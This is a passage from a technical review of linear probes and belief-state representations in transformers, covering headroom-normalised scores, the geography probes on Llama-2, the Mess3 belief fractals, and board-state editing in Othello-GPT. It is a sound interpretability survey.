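Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the variance that remains, on average, for someone who knows O. The difference between ceiling and floor is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

No probe on any network, trained or untrained, can score above the ceiling, which quantifies the information-theoretic objection. The floor is the score a probe must exceed to count as evidence of anything beyond O, though a bad probe can score below it.

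The Zero-One-Random process shows how much U depends on the choice of O. Suppose a probe decodes the phase with 90% accuracy. (For categories, Garg uses accuracy in place of R².) If O is only the last symbol, it allows a correct guess of the phase two-thirds of the time, whereas a long enough history always determines the phase. U is then (0.90 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 0.7. But the last three symbols are enough to determine the phase, so if O contains them, the floor is 1 and there is no headroom. No probe score could then show that the network does more than match the six possible triples.

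Headroom can vanish because the target stops depending on the hidden variable that the network has to infer, which raises the floor towards the ceiling, or because the input stops revealing that variable, which lowers the ceiling towards the floor. Garg demonstrates this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several scientific studies into one estimate. They learn from correct answers, so they aren't predictive learners in the strict sense. The network receives each study's estimate and sampling variance. To weight the studies properly, it also has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies, which is hidden. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight, and O was the list of sampling variances.

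On noisier data than the networks had trained on, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the hidden variable. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. U, the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered, went from 0.78 to 0.82. The drop in R² is therefore not evidence that the representation had broken down.

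### Scoring the geography claim

Nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly for published language-model probes, because predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge of the world. Garg therefore sets it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. For the floor, O was the count of each two- to four-character fragment in the name. Predictors trained on these counts, without a language model, reached an R² of 0.61 on world places.

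That is a surprisingly high score for spelling, but place names often contain clues to location. Some strings in the dataset include a state, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". A predictor can also learn from its training places which letter patterns are common in which parts of the world, but this doesn't help it locate a town whose name follows no pattern. In the strict information-theoretic sense, the name still determines the location, but a predictor needs knowledge from elsewhere to use that. The margin above the spelling baseline measures what the language model adds through its own training.

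For the larger model, U is (0.911 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 0.77.

| Dataset | Spelling floor | Published R² (7B / 70B) | U (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
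| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

For world and US places, the probes recover 63% to 77% of the headroom, so spelling can't explain the result. Spelling can explain the New York City scores, because the smaller model's score is below the floor and the larger model's 0.36 is within the floor's confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities. These scores neither support nor refute that, since the larger model may just be better at using the borough names and numbers in the strings, and a poor probe score can't show that a map is absent.

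A probe could beat the spelling floor even if the model has no map. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn a latitude and longitude for each country from its training data and put every place near the middle of its country, so the geometry would come from the probe rather than the model. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than the place's own prediction, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the larger model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far better than chance. When they left out a New York borough, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43. The probe tended to place held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position, which they call weak evidence for a real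 spatial representation.

Barenholtz (2026) is more sceptical in *World Properties without World Models*. A predictor that always gives the average coordinates of a place's true country scores about 0.96, higher than Llama-2. Within countries, the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions correlated only weakly with the true coordinates (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude). When a whole continent was left out of the fitting, every representation tested did worse on that continent than guessing the average coordinates of its places.

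Barenholtz also built a more demanding floor from static word vectors. Each word has a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words it tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors for the words in each place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. A second set of vectors reached 0.79. It had one vector per Wikipedia article, which removes confusion between places that share a name. On the same places, Llama-2 reached about 0.9. With 0.79 as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, U is roughly a half. The comparison slightly disadvantages Llama-2, which has to identify the place from its name. Llama-2 was also much more precise, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km.

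The activations contain some geography finer than country membership, and more of it than the original probe brought out. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear function of country membership could predict, then fitted a new probe to the rest. This probe could not place anything on a world map, but its predictions within countries correlated with the true values at about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. It is less clear whether this finer geography amounts to a map.

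The same kind of check gives very different results for other well-known probes. Garg found that word counts alone predict a chatbot user's age, gender, education and social status with 92% to 98% accuracy in a set of role-played conversations. The published probes score 94% to 98%, so they show almost nothing beyond what is in the text. Probes for whether a statement is true do better. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the published probes are right 97% of the time, while a predictor based on wording is at chance (49%).

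### Information that the network never uses

None of these controls shows that the network uses the decoded variable. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers trained networks on data where some property had the same value in every example, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to decode the property from the trained networks. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to find variables the network might use, which researchers can then test by changing the activations and watching the output. They also warn that a low score doesn't prove a variable is absent, since the probe may be too weak to extract it.

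A natural hypothesis is that a predictive network encodes a feature exactly when the feature helps it predict the next token. In 2026, a researcher tested this hypothesis on small transformers in seven domains, including board games, Bach's music and flight records. For two of the domains, the researcher published numerical predictions before training the networks, and so could not quietly adjust the hypothesis afterwards.

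The first of these networks learned to predict paths through 8-by-8 mazes. The next step depends on the current cell and the goal, but not on where the path began. By the rule, a probe late in the path should find little trace of the starting cell, which the researcher defined as a score no more than 0.10 above that for an untrained network. The prediction failed, because the probe scored 0.20 on the trained network and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of about 0.15.

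The researcher then weakened the rule. Attention can copy tokens forward from distinctive positions, such as the first, so a network might carry these tokens whether or not they help. Under the revised rule, useless features that the network would have to compute along the way should still be absent. The next test used web server request logs. As predicted, a probe could decode the size of the first request in a session, with a gap of 0.17. But it could also decode a running count of large responses, which should have been absent under the revised rule. The gap for that count was 0.29, and 0.22 after controlling for position in the session.

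Only the claim about copying survived, and the researcher gave it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test. The networks were tiny, and for mazes and server logs the researcher checked only the networks' loss, not whether the steps they predicted were valid. It is also hard to be sure that a feature is useless. For example, a session that has had many large responses may well be more likely to produce another. Still, the failures aren't surprising in theory, because an accurate predictor may keep more than it needs, and a transformer may leave a useful variable out of its current activations and recompute it later.

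### Which stored content a good score rules out

A network could store the 3,072 strings as a lookup table, with one activation per string that switches on when that string appears. A linear probe with one weight per string could then decode the phase perfectly if it were trained on every string. It would do no better than chance on strings left out of its training, because nothing connects their activations to the others. A good score on held-out strings therefore rules out a bare lookup table, as long as the probe isn't computing the answer from a copy of the input.

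This doesn't rule out memorisation in a broader sense. No general rule gives the latitude of Ouagadougou, so a language model has to learn it from text about that city or region. The held-out score shows that the model stores such facts in a shared format, so weights fitted to some cities also work for others.

A high decoding score rules out local statistics as the explanation only if it beats a baseline built from those statistics. The spelling baseline accounts for letter patterns but not for which words tend to occur together, and a richer set of word associations could always raise the baseline further.

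Probes are weakest at distinguishing a learner that has stored its training sources from one that has learned a general rule. Given new draws from either urn in the earlier example, a probe could decode the proportion of red balls from both the learner that stored the urns and the one that counts. Telling them apart requires testing them on an urn that neither learner was trained on. Leaving Africa out of a probe's training data isn't enough, because Llama-2 had already trained on text about Africa.

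## Experiments on data with a known hidden process

For a small artificial process, an experimenter can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would represent after each context. Nobody can do this for a city's name, which made the place-name probes hard to score. The experimenter writes a process with hidden states, uses the update rule to compute the ideal belief state for every context, and trains a transformer on the symbols alone to predict the next one. A probe then tests whether the transformer's activations match the belief states. Each context determines its belief state exactly, so the probe can in principle reach an R² of 1.

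### The Mess3 process

Shai and colleagues first found belief states in transformers this way in 2024. Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process has a 90% chance of staying in its current state and a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two. It then emits the new state's letter 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time.

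An observer who sees A as the first letter assigns the three hidden states probabilities of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the first probability to 0.97. If the second letter is B instead, the probabilities become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05), whereas B followed by A gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The probabilities therefore depend on the order of the letters, and the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state.

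The three probabilities add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. When a letter arrives, the update rule maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards that letter's corner. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces copies within copies, forming a fractal. Nothing in strings like ABABCAB suggests this shape, so predicting that the network will represent it is a demanding test.

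The network had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Shai and colleagues ran every possible context through it and fitted a linear regression from the final-layer activations to the three belief probabilities. The regression identified a plane in the 64-dimensional space in which the activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

A regression with 64 inputs might produce a fractal from almost any data, so the researchers ran several controls. When they assigned the same beliefs to the wrong contexts, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted it on 20% of the contexts and tested it on the other 80%, the error stayed about the same. The fractal also emerged gradually over training, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), a benchmark built on known hidden processes,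 adds a direct comparison with an untrained transformer.

The 80% of contexts were new to the regression but not to the network. Training drew 64 million sequences, and only 59,049 different strings of ten letters exist, so the network had been trained on most of them many times. The control is still evidence against a bare lookup table, but it only shows how the network arranges familiar contexts and doesn't test how it handles new ones.

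Mess3 has another weakness as a test. The probability that the next letter is A is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C, so the belief and the next-letter forecast contain the same information. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must have that information just before its output. The fractal therefore can't show whether the network keeps anything beyond its forecast of the next letter.

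### Beliefs with identical next-symbol forecasts

For that reason, Shai and colleagues also trained a network on the Random-Random-XOR process, which repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. Elman had given his recurrent network the same task. No two bits are correlated, so statistics about pairs of bits don't help predict the next one. An ideal observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit.

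The regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer, including the final one. It succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one vector. This fits the theory, in which distinctions that don't affect the next bit can disappear just before the output.

Across all pairs of belief states, the distances between the network's versions closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched the distances between next-bit forecasts much less well (R² of 0.31). The regression had been trained to reproduce the beliefs, so the contrast between the two figures is more informative than the 0.95 alone. If the activations had held only next-bit forecasts, the regression could not have separated beliefs that share a forecast.

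A network can predict well without storing the beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly but has no linear belief geometry.

### Longer training and steering

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained sixteen networks on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The prediction error and the error in decoding beliefs fell smoothly together. In one further run of 100 million steps, the decoding error stopped falling, rose and began to level off. If the activations were approaching the exact beliefs, it should have kept falling. A transformer of finite size can't compute the beliefs exactly, and Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network settles on a nearby approximation and happens to pass closer to the true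 beliefs on the way.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether the belief plane affects the output. They shifted the activations of Shai and colleagues' trained Mess3 network along the plane towards a chosen belief, then compared the resulting letter probabilities with those the belief implies. They tested three planes, found by ordinary regression, regression with a penalty on large weights, and direct optimisation of the effect on the output.

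| How they found the plane | Error in decoding beliefs | Error after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Optimising the effect on the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The ordinary plane decoded the beliefs about forty times more accurately than the penalised one, yet moving the activations along it had almost no effect. This is because the regression weight for each independent direction in the activations is that direction's covariance with the target divided by its variance. If the activations barely vary along a direction, the divisor is close to zero, and even a slight correlation produces a very large weight. One such direction accounted for over 90% of the ordinary probe's squared weight. The penalty prevents this by adding a constant to the divisor.

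The sharpest picture of the fractal therefore came from directions that hardly affect the output, while the directions that do affect it give a somewhat distorted picture. The steering result is good evidence that the network's output depends on something close to the belief. But Emneby and colleagues edited the activations immediately before the output layer, where belief and next-letter forecast coincide, so their test doesn't show that earlier layers compute with beliefs.

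### How attention carries out the updating

The update rule works one symbol at a time, with each belief computed from the last. A transformer's attention works differently: each position collects a weighted sum of vectors from all the earlier positions at once, and the vector from each position can depend only on what is stored there. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the closest thing to belief updating that attention can do:

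constrained belief = starting belief + sum over past symbols of (belief given that symbol alone − starting belief)

Each past symbol contributes a separate correction, as if it were the only one the observer had seen. Older symbols matter less because the hidden state may have changed since. If x is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x at every step.

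In one version of Mess3, the process moves to each other state with probability 15%, and each state emits its own letter 60% of the time. Seeing an A shifts the belief over the three states from (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). One step later, 55% of that shift remains. If a B then arrives, adding the remaining shift from the A and the shift from the B to the starting belief gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13), while the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). The gap grows when the letters all favour the same state. After a long run of As, the sum gives the first state a probability of 0.93, while the exact belief gives it 0.82.

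Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on this version and others, and found the predicted scheme inside them. The vectors that attention passed along formed three clusters, one per letter, pointing towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights fell by about the predicted factor with each step back, almost regardless of the letters at those positions. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched the constrained beliefs rather than the exact ones. The layer's second half, a small network that works on each position separately, then reshaped this fractal into the exact belief geometry.

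The theory also predicted that when x is above one third, a single attention head (one set of attention weights) should fail and two heads with opposite vectors should succeed. Above one third, the process usually leaves its state, so seeing an A is evidence against A's state at the next step and for it at the step after that. The factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the correction changes sign with every step, but attention weights can't be negative. The trained networks behaved as predicted. The theory was wrong about a detail, the sign of the input vectors at the first two positions, and it fitted less well when the states emitted their own letters less than 20% or more than 60% of the time. In the published version, Piotrowski and colleagues extend the account to deeper networks, in which later layers refine the first layer's result.

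Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe a similar small network quite differently in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They trained a one-layer transformer on a single process with three hidden states, and it attended mostly to a few recent symbols. A linear probe could read those symbols from the activations after attention, and the network's output weights nearly matched those of the best linear predictor that uses the last eight symbols. On this account, the network is a finite-window predictor, related to the n-gram model.

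The two accounts overlap despite their different vocabulary, because a sum with one correction per recent symbol is a linear function of a window of recent symbols. When old evidence fades quickly, a network that approximately tracks beliefs may be the same as one that weights recent symbols sensibly. The warping that follows the sum goes beyond a weighted window, since the exact belief depends on combinations of symbols and not just on their sum.

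### Five hidden factors in one stream

A learner could not store a probability for every possible state of the world, because there are too many states. But many worlds consist of separate parts, and a learner could track each part on its own. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks do this, using data from five small processes run side by side. At each step, the five outputs were combined into one of 432 tokens, and nothing in the token marked it as a combination.

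Three of the processes were versions of Mess3. The other two, called Bloch Walks, have no finite set of hidden states, but an observer can still track each with two numbers. Simplex, the group behind this line of research, reports in a summary that networks trained on such processes represent this compact description rather than beliefs over ordinary hidden states. This affects what "recovering the hidden process" can mean, because infinitely many machines can generate the same data, and nothing in predictive training favours the one the experimenter wrote.

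A joint description of all five processes has 3⁵ = 243 probabilities that sum to 1, so it varies in 242 dimensions. But if the processes are independent, the probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so five separate descriptions with two free numbers each contain the same information in 10 dimensions.

The trained networks used about 10 dimensions. At the start of training, it took around 100 dimensions to account for 95% of the variance in the activations. By the end it took 11, whereas the joint description would have needed 135. Networks with a residual stream of 480 numbers gave similar results, so the small number was not due to a lack of room. To see where each process was stored, the experimenters varied the output of one process at a time while keeping the other four fixed. The activations changed along a different set of directions for each process,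 and the five sets were nearly at right angles to one another. Even the vectors that the network assigns to single tokens, before it processes any context, had split into parts that matched the five processes.

Rote memorisation is a much less plausible explanation here than it was for Mess3, because there are more than 10²¹ possible sequences of eight tokens and no network could store a useful share of them. But, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, the belief and the forecast of the next output determine each other for each of the five processes, so the result, like the Mess3 fractal, doesn't distinguish beliefs about the distant future from forecasts of the next token.

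They also tested a case in which factoring loses information, by replacing each token with a random one with probability ε. An observer can't tell which tokens are noise, and if a token is noise, none of the five updates it suggests should count. Beliefs about the five processes therefore become correlated, and five separate descriptions can't express this correlation. At every noise level, the networks' representations still shrank to roughly 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with a lot of noise they slowly spread into more dimensions, which improved the networks' predictions.

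Shai and colleagues call this an inductive bias, meaning a tendency of the learning system that the data don't require. A likely reason is that the separate descriptions are easy to learn and capture most of what helps prediction, so adding the correlations improves it only slightly. A network could still keep some information about correlations in the last 5% of the variance, which the measurement ignores because it counts only the dimensions that hold 95%. Recurrent networks also favoured separate descriptions, though larger ones did so less cleanly.

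### A hidden variable planted in written text

None of these streams resembles language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) put a known hidden variable into prose generated by Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. Jerpelea chose eight directions in the model's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. At every token, Jerpelea added one of the eight directions to the activations, which slightly changed the model's choice of words.

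The active direction followed a hidden process whose eight states formed a ring. At each token, the process stayed in the same state with probability 95% or moved to one of the two neighbouring states. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. Jerpelea could compute an ideal observer's belief at every token because the teacher model's probabilities under each of the eight states were available.

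A linear probe on the new network, which never had access to the teacher, predicted these beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The state with the highest predicted probability was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing.

However, much of this score doesn't depend on tracking the process. A control network was trained on text with the same eight directions, but with a hidden state that jumped to any other state at random rather than following the ring. On the ring documents it still reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. After twenty tokens in one state, the words themselves reveal the state, and knowing the route there adds little. Only the difference of 0.08 between the two networks could come from learning how the states follow one another. Consistent with this, the networks did equally well on the first stretch of each document,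 before any change of state, where knowledge of the ring doesn't help.

### The false ring

Jerpelea also asked whether the network had arranged the eight states in a ring, which is a separate question from whether it represents a belief about which state is active. The obvious method is to average the activations over all tokens in each state and plot the eight averages along the two directions in which they vary most. The averages formed a neat ring in the right order.

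But short-term memory alone would produce that ring. Just after a move from state 2 to state 3, the activations still carry traces of state 2, which end up in the average for state 3. The previous state is always a neighbour on the ring, so every average shifts towards its neighbours, even if the network has learned nothing about how the states are connected. When Jerpelea removed this effect by using only the first stretch of each document, where there is no previous state to remember, the neat ring disappeared.

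A weaker circular pattern remained. Jerpelea searched for any plane in which the eight averages lie on a circle in the right order, and the best fit explained 38% of their variance. An average ordering explains two sevenths, or 29%, because the fit may use two of the seven dimensions in which eight points can vary. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring, the true order fitted best, whereas in the control networks it ranked near the middle. So the network probably did pick up the ring from the text, but the effect is small. The result comes from a single ring and a single teacher, and Jerpelea didn't test whether changing the ring changes the network's predictions.

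### Searching a pretrained model

In an ordinary language model, researchers have to search for belief geometry without knowing the hidden variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tried this on Gemma-2-9B. Levinson took the 16,384 directions, or features, that a sparse autoencoder had found in one layer, grouped those that lay in similar subspaces, and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. On a small transformer trained on five known processes, the method recovered all five, but only roughly (mean R² of 0.61). In Gemma, it found thirteen candidate groups.

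The data can form a triangle even if the model does not represent a mixture of possibilities. For example, one feature might respond to instructions, another to advertising and a third to page metadata. Because each covers its own kind of text, together they spread the data over a triangle. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact. If tiling fully explains the triangle, the best single feature should predict the model's next-token probabilities as well as the position in the triangle does. If the position does represent a mixture of possibilities, it should predict those probabilities better than the best single feature does.

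Five of the thirteen candidates passed this test in at least one of two settings, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. Three random groups are too few for a firm comparison, because all three would fail about 29% of the time even if candidates and random groups were equally likely to pass. The position in a triangle also combines information from several features, and it could beat the best single feature for that reason alone. Levinson raises this possibility for one of the strongest candidates.

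Steering tests were largely inconclusive. Levinson pushed the model's activations towards one corner and had another language model judge whether the text that followed fitted that corner's description. The best candidate, whose corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, scored 0.42, compared with 0.36 for a random group. It had also passed the prediction test only near the corners and failed in the middle of the triangle, where a real mixture should matter most. This is one possible way to look for beliefs in a language model, but it has not yet produced a clear case.

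Dai and colleagues prompted pretrained models with strings from known hidden processes. Across twelve models and 75 processes, the predictions generally approached the ideal as the string grew longer, but no single algorithm matched the models' behaviour throughout. Some information that a probe could decode from earlier layers had no effect on the output, because later computation bypassed it.

### What small processes leave open

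Most of these networks were tested on the same process they were trained on. A network can do well on such a test by storing the details of that one process, so this setup does not address the urn problem from the start. In Piotrowski and colleagues' account, those details are visible in the attention weights, which fade with distance as fast as the process's state stops depending on its earlier states. If the process suddenly began to change state more often, the theory gives no reason to expect those weights to adjust.

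The other difficulty is the small size of the processes in the 2024 experiments, which had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Beliefs over the hidden states of natural language would have far more dimensions than any residual stream, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge, so a language model could hold them only in compressed form. One way to compress them would be to split the world into separate parts, but nobody has a list of the parts of language to check such a split against.

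Board games lie between the two. In Othello, for example, the moves so far determine the board exactly, so an ideal observer is never unsure of it, and the experimenter knows the correct internal state at every move. But Othello has far too many possible boards for a network to give each its own dimension.

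## Experiments that edit a network's internal board state

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A player with no such move passes. A transcript lists only the squares played, so a network trained on transcripts isn't given the board, the disc colours or the rules.

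A transcript lists moves but doesn't record how they change the colours of discs already on the board. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 and turns it black. If White replies C6, that disc turns white again, and Black may play D6 next. If White replies C4, the disc stays black and D6 is illegal. No transcript mentions D5, because the four centre squares are full from the start, but a network needs the colour of the disc there to predict which moves are legal.

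Memorising Othello games helps a predictor only a little, because there are about 24.6 million legal ways to play the first ten moves, and a full game has up to sixty.

### The original experiment

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was one token. In new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on about 110,000 championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

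To test for memorisation, the researchers replaced the 20 million training games with a set that left out one of the four possible first moves, which removes a quarter of possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%. Some boards from the missing games may have come up in training, because different move orders can lead to the same board, but the network receives only moves.

Next they trained probes to label every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that a nonlinear probe might itself have computed the board.

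The third step addressed that doubt by changing the board inside the network. Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, picked one square and chose a new state for it. They then adjusted the activations at the last move so that the probe's output moved towards the edited board:

x′ = x − α × (slope of the probe's loss, measured against the edited board)

Here x is the activation vector and α is the step size. The update works the same way as in training, except that it changes the activations instead of the parameters. The network computed its next layer from the edited activations, the researchers edited that layer too, and so on up to the last layer, which gives the move predictions.

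After C5 and C6 in the example above, Black can legally play C7, D6, E3 or F4. If D5 were black, D6 would be illegal, while B7 and F3 would become legal. So if the network computes its predictions from the board stored in those activations, changing D5 to black there should remove D6 from the predicted moves and add B7 and F3.

To score an edit, the researchers compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's N most probable moves. Each illegal move included and each legal move left out counted as an error. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means that the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least 94% of cases.

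Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can reach. The edited board in the example is one of these, since White's move to C6 has to flip a disc and D5 was the only one it could flip. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is hard to explain by rote memorisation, because the training sequences contain nothing about impossible boards.

The edits also show which squares a prediction depends on. In the network trained on random games, a predicted move depended almost entirely on the discs that made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because the experts in those games chose moves to win.

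### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation was "nonlinear in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that it only appeared nonlinear because of how the discs had been labelled. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

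| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common state for each square and move number) | black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6 |

A disc is black if it belongs to the player about to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. This is the exclusive-or pattern again (with the answers reversed), which only a nonlinear probe can decode from two separate activations. The survey's caution was therefore partly right, because the probe was doing some of the computing, though only this last step. Othello's rules are the same for both players, so the relative coding also lets the network use one set of computations for both. Some of the network's attention heads attend only to every second move, which in most games means the moves of one player.

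Labelling discs as "mine" or "theirs" made editing much simpler. To change a disc from theirs to mine, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the residual stream at every layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 for the older method. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors. Editing with a single fixed direction gives better evidence of an internal board state than searching through activation space, because a search can more easily find activations that produce the right moves for some other reason.

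They also found a direction for discs that had just flipped. Subtracting it from the activations for one such disc reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, measured against the board without that flip. So the network's predictions depend on changes to the board as well as on its current state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes tracking a changing situation, as this network does, from storing fixed facts.

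A linear probe for the whole board uses 192 directions, three for each of the 64 squares, which could be unrelated to one another. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that squares and colours are distinct concepts. Their probes build each direction from a part for the square and a part for the colour, and reveal structure that the directions share.

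### How much of the board follows without any flips

Much of the board is easy to guess from the moves, because a square is empty until someone plays on it and many discs still belong to whoever placed them. Garg measured how much of the board can be guessed this way, using the floor and headroom described earlier. The floor here comes from predictors that receive the move number, the square, who placed a disc there and how long ago, but never simulate a flip. In effect, they receive the board as it would be if discs never changed colour.

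These predictors label 80% of all squares correctly, but only 64% of occupied ones. Most of their correct labels are for empty squares. The maximum possible accuracy is 100%, because the moves determine the board.

| Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Nonlinear: black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
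| Linear: mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe is 74% accurate, which is better than the 46% from always guessing the most common state but worse than the predictors without flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The mine/theirs probe recovers 92% of what the flips add, which placement alone can't explain. Garg trained the probes on fewer positions than the original researchers had, so the recovered shares are probably too low. The smaller training set affected the nonlinear probe most, which reached 89%, compared with 98% for Li and colleagues' probe.

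Garg also warns that a baseline with rough rules for guessing flips would set a higher floor and so lower these shares. The score therefore doesn't show whether the network works out flips by a general method or by many rough rules.

### Other networks and other rules

In 2025, researchers trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello moves. The models learned very similar board features, which suggests that these features are not a fluke of one network. The researchers report up to 99% accuracy in linking the features to the board without labelled examples.

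In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single networks on mixtures of standard Othello and a variant. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal next to any disc of the player's own colour. They then fitted separate probes for the two games in each mixture. Probe directions fitted to standard Othello could edit the board in the variant nearly as well as the variant's own directions, even where the two sets were only moderately similar, so the network had not built a separate board for each game.

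When an opening is legal in both games but leads to different boards, the network's best prediction is a weighted mixture of the legal moves in each. Chawla and colleagues found a component in the middle layers that carries information about which game is being played. By steering it, they could control which rules the network applied to an ambiguous opening.

They also built a version of Othello with the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. In a network trained on both versions, the probe directions for the two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles). After the best possible rotation, the similarity rose to 0.98. Rotation alone brings random directions up to 0.68, so only the similarity above that level is evidence of shared structure. A more demanding test applied a single rotation to the network's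 activations while it read a standard game. At every layer but the last, the network then predicted the right moves for the scrambled version almost perfectly.

The structure therefore doesn't depend on which token names which square. But the two boards are encoded in different directions, so the network may hold two copies of the same method. We also can't tell from the match what the method is, because two copies of a long list of rules could differ by a rotation too.

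### A bag of heuristics

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) investigates how the network computes the board from the moves and the legal moves from the board. One neuron in an early layer follows a rule about a single column. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, since a disc on A4 may well trap its neighbours. But it is wrong on some boards, because it depends only on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on whose discs they hold. The network then takes more layers to reach the correct colours, as other rules outweigh this one.

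The probability that a probe assigns to a square often rises and falls several times across the layers before it settles, as one would expect if the network were adding up the outputs of many unreliable rules. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number. This is a useful but crude guide to which moves are legal, because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves and often are near the end.

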